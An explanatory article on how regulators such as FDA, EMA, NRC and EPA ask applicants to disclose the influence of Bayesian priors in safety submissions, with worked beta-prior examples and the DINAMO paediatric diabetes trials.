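# Regulatory requirements to disclose the influence of priors in Bayesian safety submissions

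## How a prior can decide a safety claim

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and nuclear plants often have to judge claims about rare harms. A test programme of affordable size will usually record few or no cases of such harm, so it provides little direct evidence. Bayesian statistics lets an applicant use other evidence as well. The applicant first expresses what earlier studies, similar products or expert judgement suggest about the risk as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the new data. When the new data are few, the result can depend mostly on the prior, so regulators ask applicants to disclose what the prior contributed.

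### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Let θ (theta) stand for an unknown quantity, say the rate of a serious side effect. Before the data arrive, the analyst spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values of θ. That is the prior, P(θ). The likelihood, P(data | θ), is the probability of the results that the study obtained, worked out for each possible value of θ in turn. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution for θ once the data are in:

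P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) × P(θ) / P(data)

The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each candidate value of θ by how probable the data would be if that value were true. Dividing by P(data), which is the same for every candidate, makes the probabilities total 1 again.

In a small example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares two priors for the rate of a serious adverse event in its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010). The first is an informative prior, which brings outside evidence or judgement into the analysis. It favours low rates but leaves a probability of about 0.38 that the rate is above 40%. The second is a flat prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely and so puts that probability at 0.60. After one of ten patients has the event, the probability falls to about 0.04 with the informative prior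 and about 0.03 with the flat prior, so data from ten patients remove most of the difference between the two analyses.

The flat prior can serve here as a reference prior, a minimally informative prior that analysts use for comparison to see what the new data support with little outside information. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) recommends this comparison when the main analysis uses an informative prior.

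### Why applicants bring in outside evidence

Borrowing means using data from earlier or related studies, through the prior, to support a conclusion about the present case. The most obvious reason to borrow is cost, because a sponsor who can count good existing evidence about a product may be able to run a smaller or shorter trial. FDA explains that devices suit borrowing well because they tend to act physically and locally and to change in small steps, so results from the last model provide information about the next one. Sponsors have also borrowed data for biological products and drugs. Rebyota is a biological product that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. Its sponsor included data from an earlier phase 2 trial in the primary analysis of its phase 3 trial, and the FDA approved it in 2022. For the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin, supporting analyses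 of trials in children used results from adults.

Nuclear engineers use priors for a different reason, which is that some parts have hardly ever failed. A probabilistic risk assessment is a model that computes how often accidents should occur from the failure rates of parts and the chance of human error, so it requires a failure rate for every part. *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers both generic estimates and estimates for a particular plant. An analyst can take the generic estimate as a prior and update it with the plant's own records. Without a prior or something similar, a pump with no recorded failures would get a failure rate of zero.

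Prior influence is the extent to which a conclusion depends on the prior rather than on the new data. It is a concern mainly when the prior borrows information from other sources. Some Bayesian trials borrow nothing and use the method to adapt the trial as results come in, often with a prior that carries very little information. FDA describes how strong prior influence can be in trials with children. If the prior included adult results at full strength, the adult evidence alone would already meet the usual criteria for success, and would often overwhelm the children's data whatever those data were.

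Borrowing is legitimate only if the old cases can inform the new one, a condition called exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if nobody could do better than chance at matching the results to their labels. The same idea applies to whole studies. Suppose two past trials of a device found adverse event rates of 5% and 7%. FDA considers a new trial exchangeable with them if nothing indicates whether its rate will fall below, between or above those two. The condition fails easily. For example, a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule should work better in patients whose tumours carry that molecule, so anyone could guess from the results which group was which.

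Patients in an old study are rarely exchangeable with patients in a new one, so analysts often make the weaker assumption that the studies' underlying rates are exchangeable. The old study still informs the new one, but each of its patients counts for less than a patient in the new study.

### A device that should fail less than once in 1,000 demands

Many safety tests have only two outcomes: the device works when called on, or it does not. Write p for the probability of failure on one demand. The usual prior for p is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

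p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works as if the analyst had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes, with an average failure rate of *a* / (*a* + *b*). After real tests, the analyst adds the new failures to *a* and the new successes to *b* to get the posterior. For example, course slides from the NRC give Beta(0.957, 190) as a prior for the probability that equipment fails to start, which is equivalent to about one failure in 191 attempts.

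For events that happen over time, such as a plant losing outside power, the corresponding prior is a gamma distribution. Its two parameters can be interpreted as an imaginary number of events and an imaginary length of exposure. The NRC slides use gamma(1.58, 43.96 reactor-critical-years), which is equivalent to roughly 1.6 events in 44 years of reactor operation.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that a safety device fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, so that p is below 0.001. From experience with an older model, it adopts the prior Beta(0.5, 499.5), which is equivalent to half a failure in 500 imaginary demands. (The parameters of a beta distribution don't have to be whole numbers.) It then tests the new device 200 times and sees no failures.

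The calculation takes three steps.

1. The prior density is proportional to p^(−0.5) × (1 − p)^(498.5).
2. The likelihood of 200 successes in a row is (1 − p)^200.
3. Multiplying the two gives p^(−0.5) × (1 − p)^(698.5), which is the shape of Beta(0.5, 699.5). This is the posterior.

The probability of the claim is the area under the curve to the left of p = 0.001, which the cumulative beta function in any spreadsheet calculates. When a is 0.5 and b is large, the result can be checked by hand, because the area is close to the probability that a standard normal variable falls within √(2b × 0.001) of zero. For the prior, b is 499.5, so the square root is 1.00 and the probability is 68%. For the posterior, b is 699.5, so the square root is 1.18 and the probability is 76%.

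For comparison, the same 200 tests turn the reference prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common choice for pass/fail data, into Beta(0.5, 200.5). The square root is now 0.63 and the probability is 47%.

| Prior | Probability of the claim before the tests | After 200 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, Beta(0.5, 499.5) | 68% | 76% |
| Reference, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2% | 47% |

The manufacturer's 76% therefore comes mostly from what the manufacturer believed before testing. The tests changed the figure by eight percentage points. Without the older model's record, the claim is about as likely to be false as true.

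The same tests raise the probability of the claim far more in the bottom row, from 2% to 47%, because Beta(0.5, 0.5) starts with substantial weight on very bad devices, including ones that fail nearly every time, and 200 clean tests rule those out. But the tests cannot separate a device that fails once in 500 demands from one that fails once in 2,000, and the claim depends on that distinction. The 47% still reflects the choice of prior, because no prior is perfectly neutral. The flat prior Beta(1, 1), which also passes for minimally informative, would have given 18%. FDA warns that where data provide little information about a quantity, a supposedly non-informative prior may put weight on values that nobody believes and may have a large effect on the estimates.

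By adding 200 to 499.5 in step 3, the manufacturer also assumes that the imaginary demands are exchangeable, one for one, with the real ones. This assumption is easy to miss, but if the new model has a different valve, or the old one worked in a cleaner environment, the sum is wrong even though the algebra is right.

### Why more testing seldom solves the problem

In principle, as FDA notes, enough data makes the prior's importance negligible next to the likelihood. If the manufacturer in the device example ran 20,000 tests and saw 10 failures, the informative prior and the reference prior would both give the claim a probability of just over 99%. With 30 failures, both would give it about 2%, so in either case there would be no need to argue about the older model.

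By contrast, a clean record over 200 tests does little to distinguish a good device from a mediocre one, because a mediocre device could easily produce one too. A device with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands, which just misses the claim, has an 82% chance of getting through 200 tests without a failure. A device with five times that rate still has a 37% chance.

To reach a 95% probability for the claim, the manufacturer would need about 1,920 failure-free tests under the reference prior and about 1,420 under its own. That is feasible for some devices, but the number of tests rises in proportion as the claimed failure rate falls. Claiming a rate below one in a million would require about 1.9 million failure-free tests under the reference prior. No applicant can supply that many when each test is a patient or a year of running a reactor. FDA's adverse event example avoided this difficulty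 because the question was whether a rate exceeded 40%, and ten patients provide considerable evidence about that. Rarer harms require more data to outweigh the prior, and they are often the ones a safety regulator most wants to exclude.

### What a reader of "76%" cannot see

If a report states only that the device meets its target with a probability of 76%, at least three different test programmes could have produced that figure. The manufacturer may have combined its informative prior with 200 tests, as above. It may have used the reference prior and run 699 tests without a failure. Or it may have started from a still more confident prior, Beta(0.5, 699.5), and tested nothing. The posterior is Beta(0.5, 699.5) in each case, so even the whole curve would not show the regulator which programme was used. In the first programme, the prior accounts for 499 successful demands that nobody carried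 out on this device.

If the regulator had set its pass mark at 65%, the device would have passed on the prior alone, before the first test. FDA warns about this kind of case, in which a favourable prior can mask unfavourable results from the new study.

A figure like this often supports one step in a longer argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a product, service or system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Someone who reads only the top-level claim is several steps removed from the prior, but any claim that relies on the 76% also relies on the older model's record, whether or not the text mentions it.

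What should the regulator ask for, then? The list in FDA's 2026 draft is long, and as guidance it recommends rather than commands, but the items that concern the prior come down to four:

- Grounds: where the prior comes from, and why that evidence applies to the present case.
- Weight: how much the prior contributes, for instance as an effective sample size, an equivalent number of patients or tests.
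- Conflict: whether the new data would be surprising if the prior were right.
- Sensitivity: what happens to the conclusion under other reasonable priors.

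## Which disclosure rules are binding and whether they are followed

No US drug or device statute mentions priors, so a sponsor who left all four items out of a submission would break no rule about them. The sponsor would still have trouble getting the trial past FDA's reviewers. Regulators' expectations vary a good deal in legal force, and people use the word "requirement" for any of four things:

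- Guidance is advice that a regulator publishes. Applicants may do something else if they still satisfy the law.
- An endorsed consensus standard is a technical document that engineers or other professionals write and a regulator then accepts as a way of meeting its expectations.
- A condition of an individual approval binds one applicant, because the regulator has written it into that applicant's licence or into a formal agreement.
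- Law means a statute, or a regulation that an agency makes under one. It binds everyone within its scope, and the regulator can turn down an application that does not comply.

Nearly everything that medicines regulators ask about priors is guidance.

### FDA's two guidance documents

FDA finalised its device guidance on 5 February 2010, nearly four years after the first draft. Its guidance for drugs and biological products is a draft from January 2026 that focuses mainly on pivotal trials, which are meant to establish that a product is effective and safe. *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* (Wilson, Mortillo and Sankaran) points out that FDA's device centre has not adopted the newer document, so device makers still work from the 2010 text.

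In both documents, FDA defines "should" to mean that it suggests or recommends something but does not require it. Sponsors may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. Those laws set general standards, which are substantial evidence of effectiveness for a drug and reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for a device. A Bayesian analysis with a poorly documented prior could in theory meet either standard, but FDA's reviewers decide whether it does. Under FDA's regulation on good guidance practices, 21 CFR 10.115, they may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement.

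The 2026 document will represent FDA's current thinking only once FDA finalises it, which it probably has not done yet. FDA promised the draft by the end of fiscal year 2025 and published it just over three months late. The promise was in a letter of commitments attached to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), the law under which drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews. In the same letter, FDA set a goal of publishing the final version within 18 months after comments closed, which they did on 13 March 2026, so the goal falls in September 2027. If the comments call for substantive changes, FDA will issue a revised draft within those 18 months, and a new 18-month period will start when comments on the revision close. FDA's *Completed PDUFA VII Deliverables*, a list with entries up to August 2026, includes only the draft. FDA cautions that the list may omit later versions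 of a document, but a final version in 2026 would have been well ahead of schedule.

### Why sponsors follow advice they could ignore

Sponsors mostly follow FDA's advice because they need its agreement before the trial starts. Different priors can lead to different decisions from the same data, so FDA expects to agree with the sponsor on both the prior information and the statistical model at the design stage. Changing either later may undermine the scientific validity of the results. FDA also advises sponsors not to switch between a Bayesian and a conventional analysis once a trial has begun. A sponsor that does not disclose its prior at the start could therefore spend years on a trial, have reviewers reject the analysis, and be left with no acceptable way to replace it.

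FDA warns that an advisory panel of outside experts may question prior information that the agency's staff and the sponsor have already accepted. It recommends that sponsors prepare to defend their choice of prior information on both clinical and statistical grounds.

For drugs, FDA also has leverage because sponsors that borrow often want an exemption from the usual limit on the Type I error rate, the chance that the design leads to approval of a product that does not work. In a conventional trial, sponsors almost always set the success criterion to keep this rate at or below 2.5%, and borrowing usually raises it. FDA can agree that a trial need not meet the limit, but it notes that the accuracy of the conclusions then depends strongly on the prior. A well-documented prior is the main thing a sponsor can offer in return for the exemption. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian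 Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, similarly interprets the draft to mean that FDA now permits Bayesian designs but wants sponsors to justify them with explicit success criteria, carefully chosen priors and evidence of how the design would perform.

FDA asks for all of this as early as possible, so that it can respond before the first patient enrols, and tells sponsors to allow time to agree on a prior with the agency. For complex designs, it also asks for a comparison with simpler ones. For example, a sponsor who proposes to borrow adult data would have to show what the trial would look like without those data.

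FDA runs a voluntary meeting programme for innovative trial designs. It accepts up to eight proposals a year, or more if resources allow, and gives each sponsor two meetings about the same design. In exchange for this extra advice, sponsors accept that FDA may present the design publicly as a case study, even before it approves the drug. FDA and the sponsor agree beforehand on what FDA may reveal.

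FDA has proposed to make such advice more routine from October 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a plan to fold the programme into standard review and give priority to the protocols of pivotal trials. A sponsor would list the critical questions it needs FDA to answer before the study can begin. The plan depends on Congress renewing the current fee law, which expires in September 2027.

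Sometimes an agreement between FDA and a sponsor becomes binding on both. The 2010 guidance suggests the choice of prior information as a topic for formal agreement meetings on devices. Under section 520(g)(7) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA must put the outcome in writing. After that, it can change the agreement only if the sponsor consents in writing or a senior official identifies a substantial scientific issue that bears on the device's safety or effectiveness. A prior that began as a recommendation to one company can gain legal protection this way, although other companies remain free to propose something different.

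### Europe's unanswered questions

European sponsors have less advice to follow. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear when regulators can accept Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials. It mostly lists what EMA still has to decide: how much weight to give prior information relative to the new data, which sensitivity analyses to require, what could replace the Type I error rate when borrowing makes that rate impossible to control, and what belongs in the study protocol and what in the application for marketing approval. These questions are practical because the agency has seen a growing number of proposals to borrow historical or external data.

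EMA took comments on the concept paper from 30 January to 30 April 2026. It planned to write the reflection paper between July 2026 and June 2027, publish a draft for three months of consultation in September 2027, and publish the final version in June 2028. The reflection paper will also be advice, and until it appears, sponsors have to agree on their priors with EMA case by case.

They can also consult guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical expectations. EMA cites three of them:

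- E9, on statistical principles (1998), allows Bayesian methods when the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are "sufficiently robust".
- E11A, on paediatric extrapolation (2024), deals with using results from adults or other children to support a drug's use in a new age group.
- E20, on adaptive designs, was still a draft when EMA cited it, in the version that ICH released for comment in 2025.

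ICH has no power to make law. In the United States, FDA publishes ICH guidelines as guidance for industry, with the same legal status as its own guidance. Statisticians can also easily disagree about whether a conclusion is robust enough to meet the condition in E9, for example when it holds under three priors but fails under a fourth.

### How NRC uses an industry standard

NRC relies on a joint standard for probabilistic risk assessments from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The agency endorses the 2009 edition, with clarifications and exceptions, in Revision 3 of its Regulatory Guide 1.200, which it announced in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). A table from Sandia National Laboratories records the NRC staff's position on each item in the standard, such as "No objection"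 or "Clarification". The standard covers priors in its treatment of failure data, and one of its checks is whether the posterior is reasonable given the relative weight of the prior and the plant's own records.

NRC's endorsement does not make the standard compulsory. NRC presents the guide as one acceptable approach for light-water reactors, the type that all US commercial nuclear power plants use. The superseded version, NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2007), already stated that regulatory guides do not replace regulations and that applicants need not comply with them. But NRC offers an incentive to follow the current guide. If an assessment meets it, NRC staff will not review the basic model in depth. They will concentrate on the key assumptions and on concerns raised by the peer reviewers, who are engineers checking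 the assessment against the standard. An applicant that uses another approach has to defend the entire model.

This incentive can weaken disclosure, because NRC staff may never look closely at a prior that the peer reviewers don't flag and nobody lists among the key assumptions. That is acceptable for a valve that hardly affects the accident frequency. For a component that dominates the result, adequate scrutiny of the prior depends on the peer reviewers doing their job.

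NRC can also make the guide binding on a particular plant by making it a condition of the plant's licence. Licences limit how long a reactor may keep running while a piece of safety equipment is out of service, and some operators have obtained amendments that let them calculate a longer limit from the plant's risk assessment. In the technical specifications attached to those licences, NRC requires the assessment to reflect the plant's design and operating experience as Regulatory Guide 1.200 specifies. The guide itself leaves operators free to use other methods, but operators with these amendments must ask NRC before using methods outside the approved ones.

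The position is less settled for newer reactor types. NRC issued a parallel guide for trial use in March 2022 and revised it in August 2026, again for trial use, as *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026). The same month, it asked for comments on *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), its draft instructions to staff on reviewing risk assessments, including systematic evaluations that are not probabilistic.

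### A disclosure rule with the force of law

The rules for a nuclear waste repository are much stricter. The US Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons work, much of it contaminated with plutonium, in deep salt beds at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires the Department to show that releases of radioactive material should stay within set limits for 10,000 years. Nobody can test this directly, so the Department uses models that need probability distributions for quantities with little data. Experts may have to supply some of these distributions.

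EPA's regulation 40 CFR 194.26, which it issued in 1996, covers this situation. The Department must identify every expert judgement that supports its application. If it used formal elicitation, a structured process for drawing probabilities or estimates out of experts, it must also:

- name the experts and their employers, and show that their knowledge fits the questions;
- hand over the questions, the background material, and records of the interviews and discussions;
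- explain the results, the reasoning behind them and the use it made of them;
- report the opinions of all the experts, including opinions that it did not use.

The last of these duties makes cherry-picking difficult. If four experts think a barrier will fail early and one thinks it will last, the Department cannot submit the one favorable opinion without disclosing the other four.

EPA also requires the Department to appoint at least five experts to a panel, at least two-thirds of whom must work for neither the Department nor its contractors. The Department can fall below either figure only if it documents a shortage of suitable people. It may not appoint members of the team requesting the judgement, or anyone who supervises or reports to the people who will use it. The public must have a reasonable opportunity to present scientific views to the panel. The Department may not substitute expert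 judgement for information that it could reasonably collect.

These duties have consequences because the Department cannot dispose of waste at WIPP without EPA's certification and must apply for recertification every five years. While reviewing the first application, EPA made the Department hold an elicitation on one uncertain input, the size of the waste particles. The Department convened a panel in May 1997, and EPA certified the site a year later.

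However, the rule binds only one applicant at one site, and it covers only expert judgement, so it would not apply to a prior that the Department built entirely from old measurements. A companion provision, 40 CFR 194.34, partly fills that gap by requiring the Department to document the probability distributions for all its uncertain inputs. But 194.26 does not require the Department to show how much the final result depends on the experts. Of the four items, EPA legally requires disclosure of grounds but gives much less attention to weight and sensitivity.

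### What published trials reveal

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well drug sponsors follow FDA's recommendations, because FDA generally keeps the contents of trial applications, including the priors, confidential while a drug is in development. Journal articles offer a partial view. Brard, Le Teuff and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian survival analysis in clinical trials*, searched for trials that had used Bayesian methods to analyse the time until an event such as death or relapse, and found 28 articles. Twenty (71%) did not define the prior for the quantity of main interest. Only four trials based the prior for the treatment effect on historical data.

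A reader of those 20 articles could not have repeated the analysis or judged how much the prior mattered. That is poor practice, but it does not prove that sponsors withhold the same information from regulators, because a journal article is much shorter than a submission. Most of the trials were in cancer, half used Bayesian methods to monitor the trial while it was running, and all predate FDA's 2026 draft. The review is better evidence of what researchers disclose voluntarily.

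FDA's examples suggest that regulators have limited experience with borrowing in the main analysis of a drug trial. Apart from Rebyota, the examples in the 2026 draft are mostly less advanced. FDA presents a trial in children with multiple sclerosis and another in a rare form of epilepsy only as proposals from the meeting programme. With so few finished cases, sponsors cannot learn much about FDA's expectations from past successes.

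For completed trials, FDA asks sponsors for documented code, the software version and, if the method uses random sampling, the random seeds, so that it can repeat the analysis. If sponsors supply these, a reviewer can try a different prior and see how the results change without relying on the sponsor's summary.

### Is the burden worth it?

Drug companies have told FDA that it is asking for too much in its 2026 draft guidance, according to *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). PhRMA, which represents large drug makers, welcomed the draft but argued that noninformative priors need less justification and checking because they contain so little information. It thought the draft could discourage sponsors from using them. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) had a similar worry about the demands on prior specification, borrowing,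 documentation and sensitivity analysis, and asked FDA not to impose more paperwork on Bayesian trials than on conventional ones. The drug maker EMD Serono wanted tiers of documentation for priors. The Duke-Margolis Institute, a health policy centre, pointed out that sponsors cannot always provide raw data, complete datasets or algorithms.

PhRMA has a fair point about large trials, where the data outweigh any vague prior, but its argument is less convincing for rare harms. In the earlier device example, switching between two vague priors changed the result a great deal. A reviewer who knew only that the manufacturer had used a "noninformative" prior could not tell which one produced the result. A manufacturer can state and justify its prior in one paragraph.

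FDA's draft also has rough tiers already. For any prior, FDA asks for a full description, a rationale for the assumptions and the information behind them. It lists eight more items for sponsors who borrow outside information in the main analysis, two of which apply only if the sponsor combines several sources or discounts the borrowed data. PhRMA would like finer, better-defined categories, and FDA could provide them without conceding much.

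BIO's case for requiring the same documentation from Bayesian and conventional trials is harder to accept. A conventional trial has no prior to document, and its limit on the Type I error rate holds whatever the sponsor believed beforehand. When FDA waives that limit, it gives up a protection against approving an ineffective product and relies instead on the sponsor's account of the prior. If that account were thin, reviewers would have neither the limit nor enough information to judge the prior.

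Still, documentation requirements can do harm. A company with a drug for a rare childhood disease may have to choose between a Bayesian trial and no trial of useful size, and if the requirements lead it to give up, patients lose the evidence. For devices, Congress has told FDA to consider the least burdensome appropriate way of evaluating effectiveness. BIO asked FDA to specify when it expects sponsors to control the Type I error rate and when that is optional. Without that guidance, a sponsor may prepare for both.

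In its comments, the American Academy of Pediatrics asked FDA to make sure sponsors justify the use of adult data case by case and do not treat children as a single group. Adult results may be a reasonable guide for a 15-year-old but a poor one for a toddler. Under this request, a sponsor that borrowed adult data for both would have to justify each use separately.

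## Justifying where a prior comes from

Of the four items, grounds takes up the most space in FDA's 2026 draft. FDA wants the description of every prior to include its parameters, so "We used a weakly informative prior" falls well short. "We used Beta(0.5, 499.5), because the older model has the same valve and failed at about this rate" is a start, since a reviewer can then ask for the older model's records.

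The sponsor should also describe any induced prior, meaning the distribution that a prior on one quantity implies for another quantity calculated from it. Doing so can expose an absurd assumption. Suppose an engineer wants to assume nothing and puts a flat prior on a device's probability of failure per demand. The device will face 1,000 demands over its life, so if that probability is above about 0.0007, the device will more likely than not fail at least once. The flat prior puts 99.9% of its probability above that value, so the engineer has unintentionally assumed that the device is almost certainly unreliable.

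A prior that borrows from earlier evidence also depends on an assumption about how that evidence relates to the new data, and FDA wants the protocol to state and support each such assumption. The strongest assumption is that all the data are equally relevant, so the sponsor can pool them. FDA advises examining this assumption more closely when a trial enrols adolescents alongside adults. A sponsor can also assume that the old results differ from the new ones by a roughly known amount, or that a formula predicts the new result from the old ones. For example, if two earlier trials covered two different groups of patients, the expected result of a trial that mixes the groups is an average of the two results, weighted by the size of each group.

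If the prior borrows outside evidence for the main analysis, the sponsor should add:

- a strong case for borrowing at all, including whether a design without borrowing would be feasible;
- a review of all the relevant evidence, including any that gives reason to doubt the drug;
- the steps it took to avoid collecting or using evidence selectively;
- a description of every source it used and every source it excluded, with reasons;
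- its method of combining the sources, if there are several.

The rest of the list deals with discounting, weight, conflict and sensitivity.

### Why the excluded studies matter

A sponsor can change a result by selecting evidence, even if everything it states is true. Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier device example has test records for five older batches, each tested on 100 demands. Three batches had no failures and two had one failure each. The manufacturer starts from the reference prior Beta(0.5, 0.5). It could add all five records and get Beta(2.5, 498.5), or add only the three without failures and get Beta(0.5, 300.5). It then tests the new device 200 times without a failure, as before. The claim is still that the device fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

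| Records behind the prior | Probability of the claim before the new tests | After 200 new tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All five batches | 4% | 8% |
| The three clean batches | 56% | 68% |

Leaving out two failures makes a very unlikely claim seem fairly likely, and 200 failure-free tests on the new device barely correct the error. In its 2010 device guidance, FDA therefore tells sponsors to include unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones.

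In the 2026 draft, FDA adds a safeguard by asking sponsors to set their criteria for including sources before they search for any, as good practice in systematic reviews requires, and to decide in advance how they will turn the sources into a prior. Sponsors should then include the full prior in the protocol before the trial begins.

However, a sponsor usually knows how its own earlier trials turned out and can write criteria that exclude those with unfavorable results. FDA suggests it can help to choose the borrowing method while the sponsor is still blinded to the results of the trials it will borrow from, but this is possible only if those results are not yet out. Otherwise, the reviewer's best protection is the list of excluded sources. An outsider can compare that list with trial registries and the agency's own files, though unpublished bench tests may not appear in either.

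A similar risk arises when a sponsor reanalyses a finished trial to match the methods of the new one. FDA sees good reasons to do this. For instance, two trials may account differently for patients who stop taking the drug, so their results don't measure quite the same thing. But the sponsor already knows the old data, and may end up with an analysis that exaggerates a lucky result.

### What makes old evidence relevant

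Evidence also has to be sound enough to support the decision. Trials that a sponsor ran for regulators will usually qualify, but hospital records and patient registries may need extra checks. Sound evidence may still not apply to the new study, so FDA lists ways an old study may differ from it: the patients, the endpoint and how investigators measured it, the treatment conditions, the age of the data, and changes in medical care since.

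FDA prefers sponsors to borrow differences between randomised groups rather than results from a single group. Suppose a sponsor adds placebo patients from an old trial to its control group. If other treatments have improved since, those patients will have done worse than comparable patients would today, and the new drug will look better than it is. The difference between drug and placebo within an old trial is less affected, because both groups received the care available at the time. It can still mislead if the drug works better in some kinds of patient and the old trial had a larger share of them than the new one.

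FDA also prefers data on individual patients to published averages. With individual records, a sponsor can drop patients who would not have qualified for the new trial, or adjust for differences in age or severity. In the proposed multiple sclerosis trial in children, the sponsor modelled how the yearly relapse rate changes with age, which made the adult data more relevant to children.

A sponsor may need to treat data sources differently within one submission. FDA gives the hypothetical example of a children's trial that compares a new drug with an approved one. The new drug has been tested only in adults, while the approved one has data from both adults and children. The sponsor should not treat all these data equally, because the adult data are less relevant to the trial than the children's data.

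### Adult diabetes data in children's trials

These criteria were hard to apply to the submissions for empagliflozin and linagliptin because type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children and adults. In a single trial called DINAMO, the manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, assigned 158 patients aged 10 to 17 at random to empagliflozin, linagliptin or placebo. The main outcome was the 26-week change in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months.

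FDA's statisticians reviewed each drug separately. Tu and Ghosh (2023) recount in *Statistical Review and Evaluation* that FDA suggested borrowing for linagliptin. The company had chosen its sample size assuming that patients' results would have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. In November 2021 FDA warned that recent diabetes trials in children had shown more variation than that, and a blinded check estimated the standard deviation at 1.65. The company declined to enrol more patients. FDA accepted this but asked for a supplementary Bayesian analysis.

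Metrum Research Group's *DINAMO Bayesian Analysis* (2023) rules out simply adding in the adult results because adults and children with type 2 diabetes are not exchangeable. Instead, the company used pharmacometric models, which predict a patient's response from drug exposure and characteristics such as starting HbA1c. It entered the DINAMO patients' starting values and simulated the trial 5,000 times.

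The justification for this came from small early studies. Sailer and Nock (2025), in *Assumption Testing PEBB*, list the main findings. Children's bodies handled both drugs much as adults' do. Linagliptin inhibited its target enzyme to a comparable degree, and empagliflozin caused comparable amounts of glucose to pass into the urine. The argument is that if a drug reaches the same concentration and has the same immediate effect, its effect on HbA1c relative to placebo should also be similar, even though the disease advances differently in children.

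The company also prepared a second prior for each drug from children's trials of another drug in the same class. The first prior had come largely from data on the drug itself in a different patient population. For the second, the company used one trial of dapagliflozin for empagliflozin and two trials of sitagliptin for linagliptin. Sailer and Tartakovsky explain in *Bayesian borrowing for pediatric extrapolation* that the company allowed for moderate differences between trials when it predicted the DINAMO result from the sitagliptin trials.

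The table gives results in percentage points of HbA1c, where a negative number means the drug lowered blood sugar relative to placebo. An analysis counted as evidence of efficacy only if it gave a probability of at least 97.5% that the drug was better than placebo.

| Drug | Basis of the prior | Average effect in the prior | Estimate after the trial | Probability that the drug beats placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
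| Empagliflozin | Almost no outside evidence | n/a | −0.84 | 99.5% |
| Empagliflozin | Pharmacometric model | −1.02 | −0.95 | over 99% |
| Empagliflozin | Dapagliflozin in children | −0.72 | −0.80 | over 99% |
| Linagliptin | Almost no outside evidence | n/a | −0.34 | 85% |
| Linagliptin | Pharmacometric model | −0.64 | −0.51 | 98% |
| Linagliptin | Sitagliptin in children | −0.25 | −0.28 | 94% |

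For empagliflozin, the choice of prior made no difference. In their other review, also titled *Statistical Review and Evaluation* (2023), Tu and Ghosh found that the conventional analysis was statistically significant and that the analyses using both priors supported it. In *Clinical Review* (2023), FDA's clinical reviewer, Shimy, recommended approval for patients aged 10 and over. The agency approved the drug for children on 20 June 2023 (HCPLive, *FDA Approves Empagliflozin, Empagliflozin plus Metformin for Pediatric Type 2 Diabetes*, 2023). The approval is a weak precedent for borrowing because FDA did not have to rely on the borrowed evidence.

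Linagliptin is the better test. On the trial data alone, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.99 to 0.30, so the drug might have helped a good deal or done slight harm. The result just passed the threshold with the pharmacometric prior but not with the sitagliptin prior. Tu and Ghosh judged the analysis with the sitagliptin prior "more reliable" and concluded that DINAMO had not established a benefit. The company did not seek a claim that linagliptin works in children, and FDA's *NDA 201280/S-027 Supplement Approval* covers a revision to the label's section on paediatric use.

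The reviewers doubted the model because it had predicted an effect of −0.64, nearly twice what the trial found. They also noted that the result depended on how much weight the model's prediction received, whereas the analysis using the sitagliptin prior failed to meet the threshold at any weight. The sitagliptin prior required only the assumption that linagliptin behaves like a typical drug of its class.

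The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. The prediction and the result differed by only about one standard error, which often happens by chance, and the trial was too small to show that the model was wrong. The last reason is stronger because two trials in children with the same disease support a prediction about children more directly than a chain of models does.

The model's prediction was also far too precise. Across the 5,000 simulations, the average effect had a standard deviation of just 0.02 points. The company's formula for converting spread into patients would have given the prediction the weight of some 14,000 patients in each group of the trial. But the spread reflected little of the chance that the model was wrong for children. The company therefore capped the prediction's weight at 100 patients per group and then mixed the prediction with a vague prior, which reduced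 its weight to about 51.

In its 2026 draft, FDA cites both drugs as cases where borrowing from adults was justified, because the reviewers found the underlying disease process similar enough in children. That is hard to reconcile with the outcome for linagliptin unless relevance only makes evidence eligible for use. The reviewers included the adult evidence in the analysis, then preferred a better-justified prior when the two disagreed.

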